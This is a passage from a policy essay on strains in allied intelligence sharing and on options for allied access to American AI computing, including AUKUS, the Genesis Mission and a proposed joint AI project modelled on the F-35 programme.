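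Some European services have since become more cautious. In October 2025 the head of Dutch military intelligence publicly worried that the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust*. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* reports that a Danish intelligence service described the United States as a potential security risk and said Washington was using its economy and technology to pressure even friendly countries. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* attributes the distrust partly to the American attack on Iran, launched without warning to European allies, and to the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

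Diplomacy on military AI has suffered as well. At a summit in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present backed a declaration on its use, and the United States and China opted out. Some delegates said that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made countries hesitant to sign (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). Just Security reports that the United States' own diplomatic process on responsible military AI stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

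None of this amounts to a general break. Intelligence services seldom reveal what they share, so a few critical statements are weak evidence about sharing as a whole. The Atlantic Council itself says the warning signs are "not yet a sea change". By September 2026, however, its *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described allies as moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence.

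Allied reactions to the limits on AI models were also mixed. Axios reports that the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting the models. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to have a say in designing such controls. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments would work with American systems where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments built alternatives, but the sum above also predicts that response. If allies think a cut-off is more likely, q falls, and contributing to a shared system becomes less attractive.

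### Should allies have access to American computing?

An ally with good data also needs computers to train AI models on it. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, published in War on the Rocks, Sofi (2026) argues that the United States has locked its AUKUS partners out of its best machines. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's supercomputers for AI research. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American. American companies got a detailed procedure for access, while the order promised foreign partners only cooperation "to the extent appropriate".

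Sofi proposes extending the companies' agreements to Australia and Britain. Officials would approve some defence projects in advance and review others case by case. Models trained on Australian submarine recordings would remain Australian, with technical safeguards to stop the United States from using them on its own. Sofi argues that the allies will otherwise have to duplicate work on slower or costlier alternatives. Britain plans a comparable supercomputer for 2027, and Amazon is building a top-secret cloud for Australia that is due the same year.

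The allies don't need Genesis to train detectors. Training the drone detector in the earlier export-control example would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the scale Sofi has in mind, could do this in 150 seconds at full speed, and a rented cluster running at a hundredth of that speed would take about four hours. Sofi's argument is stronger for very large models that combine sonar with many other kinds of data.

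The American government has several reasons for keeping control. Genesis is a domestic science programme, not an AUKUS project, and American taxpayers and companies pay for the machines. Every foreign user also adds some risk of a leak. Sofi concedes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so each researcher would have to be vetted twice. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" on the most advanced models, and blamed Europe for losing its way as a place to do business.

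Washington can also complain that its allies have not reciprocated. Trump criticised several of them in March 2026 for refusing to help secure the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war. The administration does offer allies a role, mainly as customers. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an export programme that would combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology and help finance the purchases.

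These are reasonable grounds for limiting initial access, but weaker grounds for withdrawing it without notice from an ally that already relies on it. An emergency might justify doing so, but each withdrawal gives allies another reason to build their own systems and reserve their best data for those systems.

### A small circle, a wide circle or a joint project

One option is to give a few allies deep access, and AUKUS comes closest to this. Its members can exchange raw recordings with less risk of a leak, but they miss what outsiders see, such as Norway's view of Russian submarines in the Arctic.

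Outsiders may also resent the arrangement, which Groffman calls a "layered club" in *AUKUS sees the sea*. The three members get the raw data, close partners such as Japan and South Korea get selected products, and smaller Pacific states may get only a warning. A coast guard might hear that a ship near an undersea cable is suspicious without seeing the sonar recording behind the warning. Groffman, a lawyer at a defence company, accepts that members cannot share everything, since the data can reveal the sensor. But they could explain what each tier may see and how to move up, tell outsiders how confident an assessment is, and let them question it.

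The opposite approach is to share less-sensitive material among a wider group of allies. Allied forces drive and fly related equipment in many climates, so their combined data would be more varied than any one country's. Ryseff compares this to the advantage American internet companies gained from having users in most of the world. Ryseff suggests that American and South Korean units practise by drawing on each other's spare parts during an annual exercise and checking whether their databases combine correctly. For autonomous weapons, which divide allies more, nobody would train AI on a partner's data without that partner's explicit consent.

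This approach suits records of engine wear or spare parts better than sonar recordings. A leaked maintenance record can still reveal that half a fleet is out of action, but it usually reveals less than a recording of a submarine. The meagre results of the AI Partnership for Defense suggest that a large group of allies needs a specific task like this, not just regular meetings.

In a third design, allies would build AI together while the United States kept the lead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes such a project for the most advanced general models. Governments and companies would share the cost of huge computing centres, starting with a pilot. Belfield compares the project to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 combat aircraft. Partners in that programme belonged to one of three tiers, depending partly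 on how much they paid. Their tier affected what technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how soon they got the aircraft.

Belfield compares the allied project with a purely American one and a private one. In Belfield's judgement, the allied project would be the best of the three for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second for security, because more countries would be involved, and the least feasible. The case for the project assumes that the best models will keep needing vastly more computing power. Few single-purpose military models need nearly that much, so allies could train those without the project.

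Belfield notes that the fighter programme was notorious for delays and cost overruns. Paying for a share in such a programme also does not guarantee access. Turkey was a partner and made parts for the F-35, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system that Washington feared could collect information about the aircraft. The expulsion also hurt the United States, which had to spend time and money replacing Turkey's suppliers.

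Allies would be safer from a sudden cut-off if they supplied something harder to replace, perhaps computing sites. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that limits on electricity, permits and political support threaten that lead. If American companies came to depend on data centres in Norway or Canada, Washington would have more to lose by shutting those countries out.
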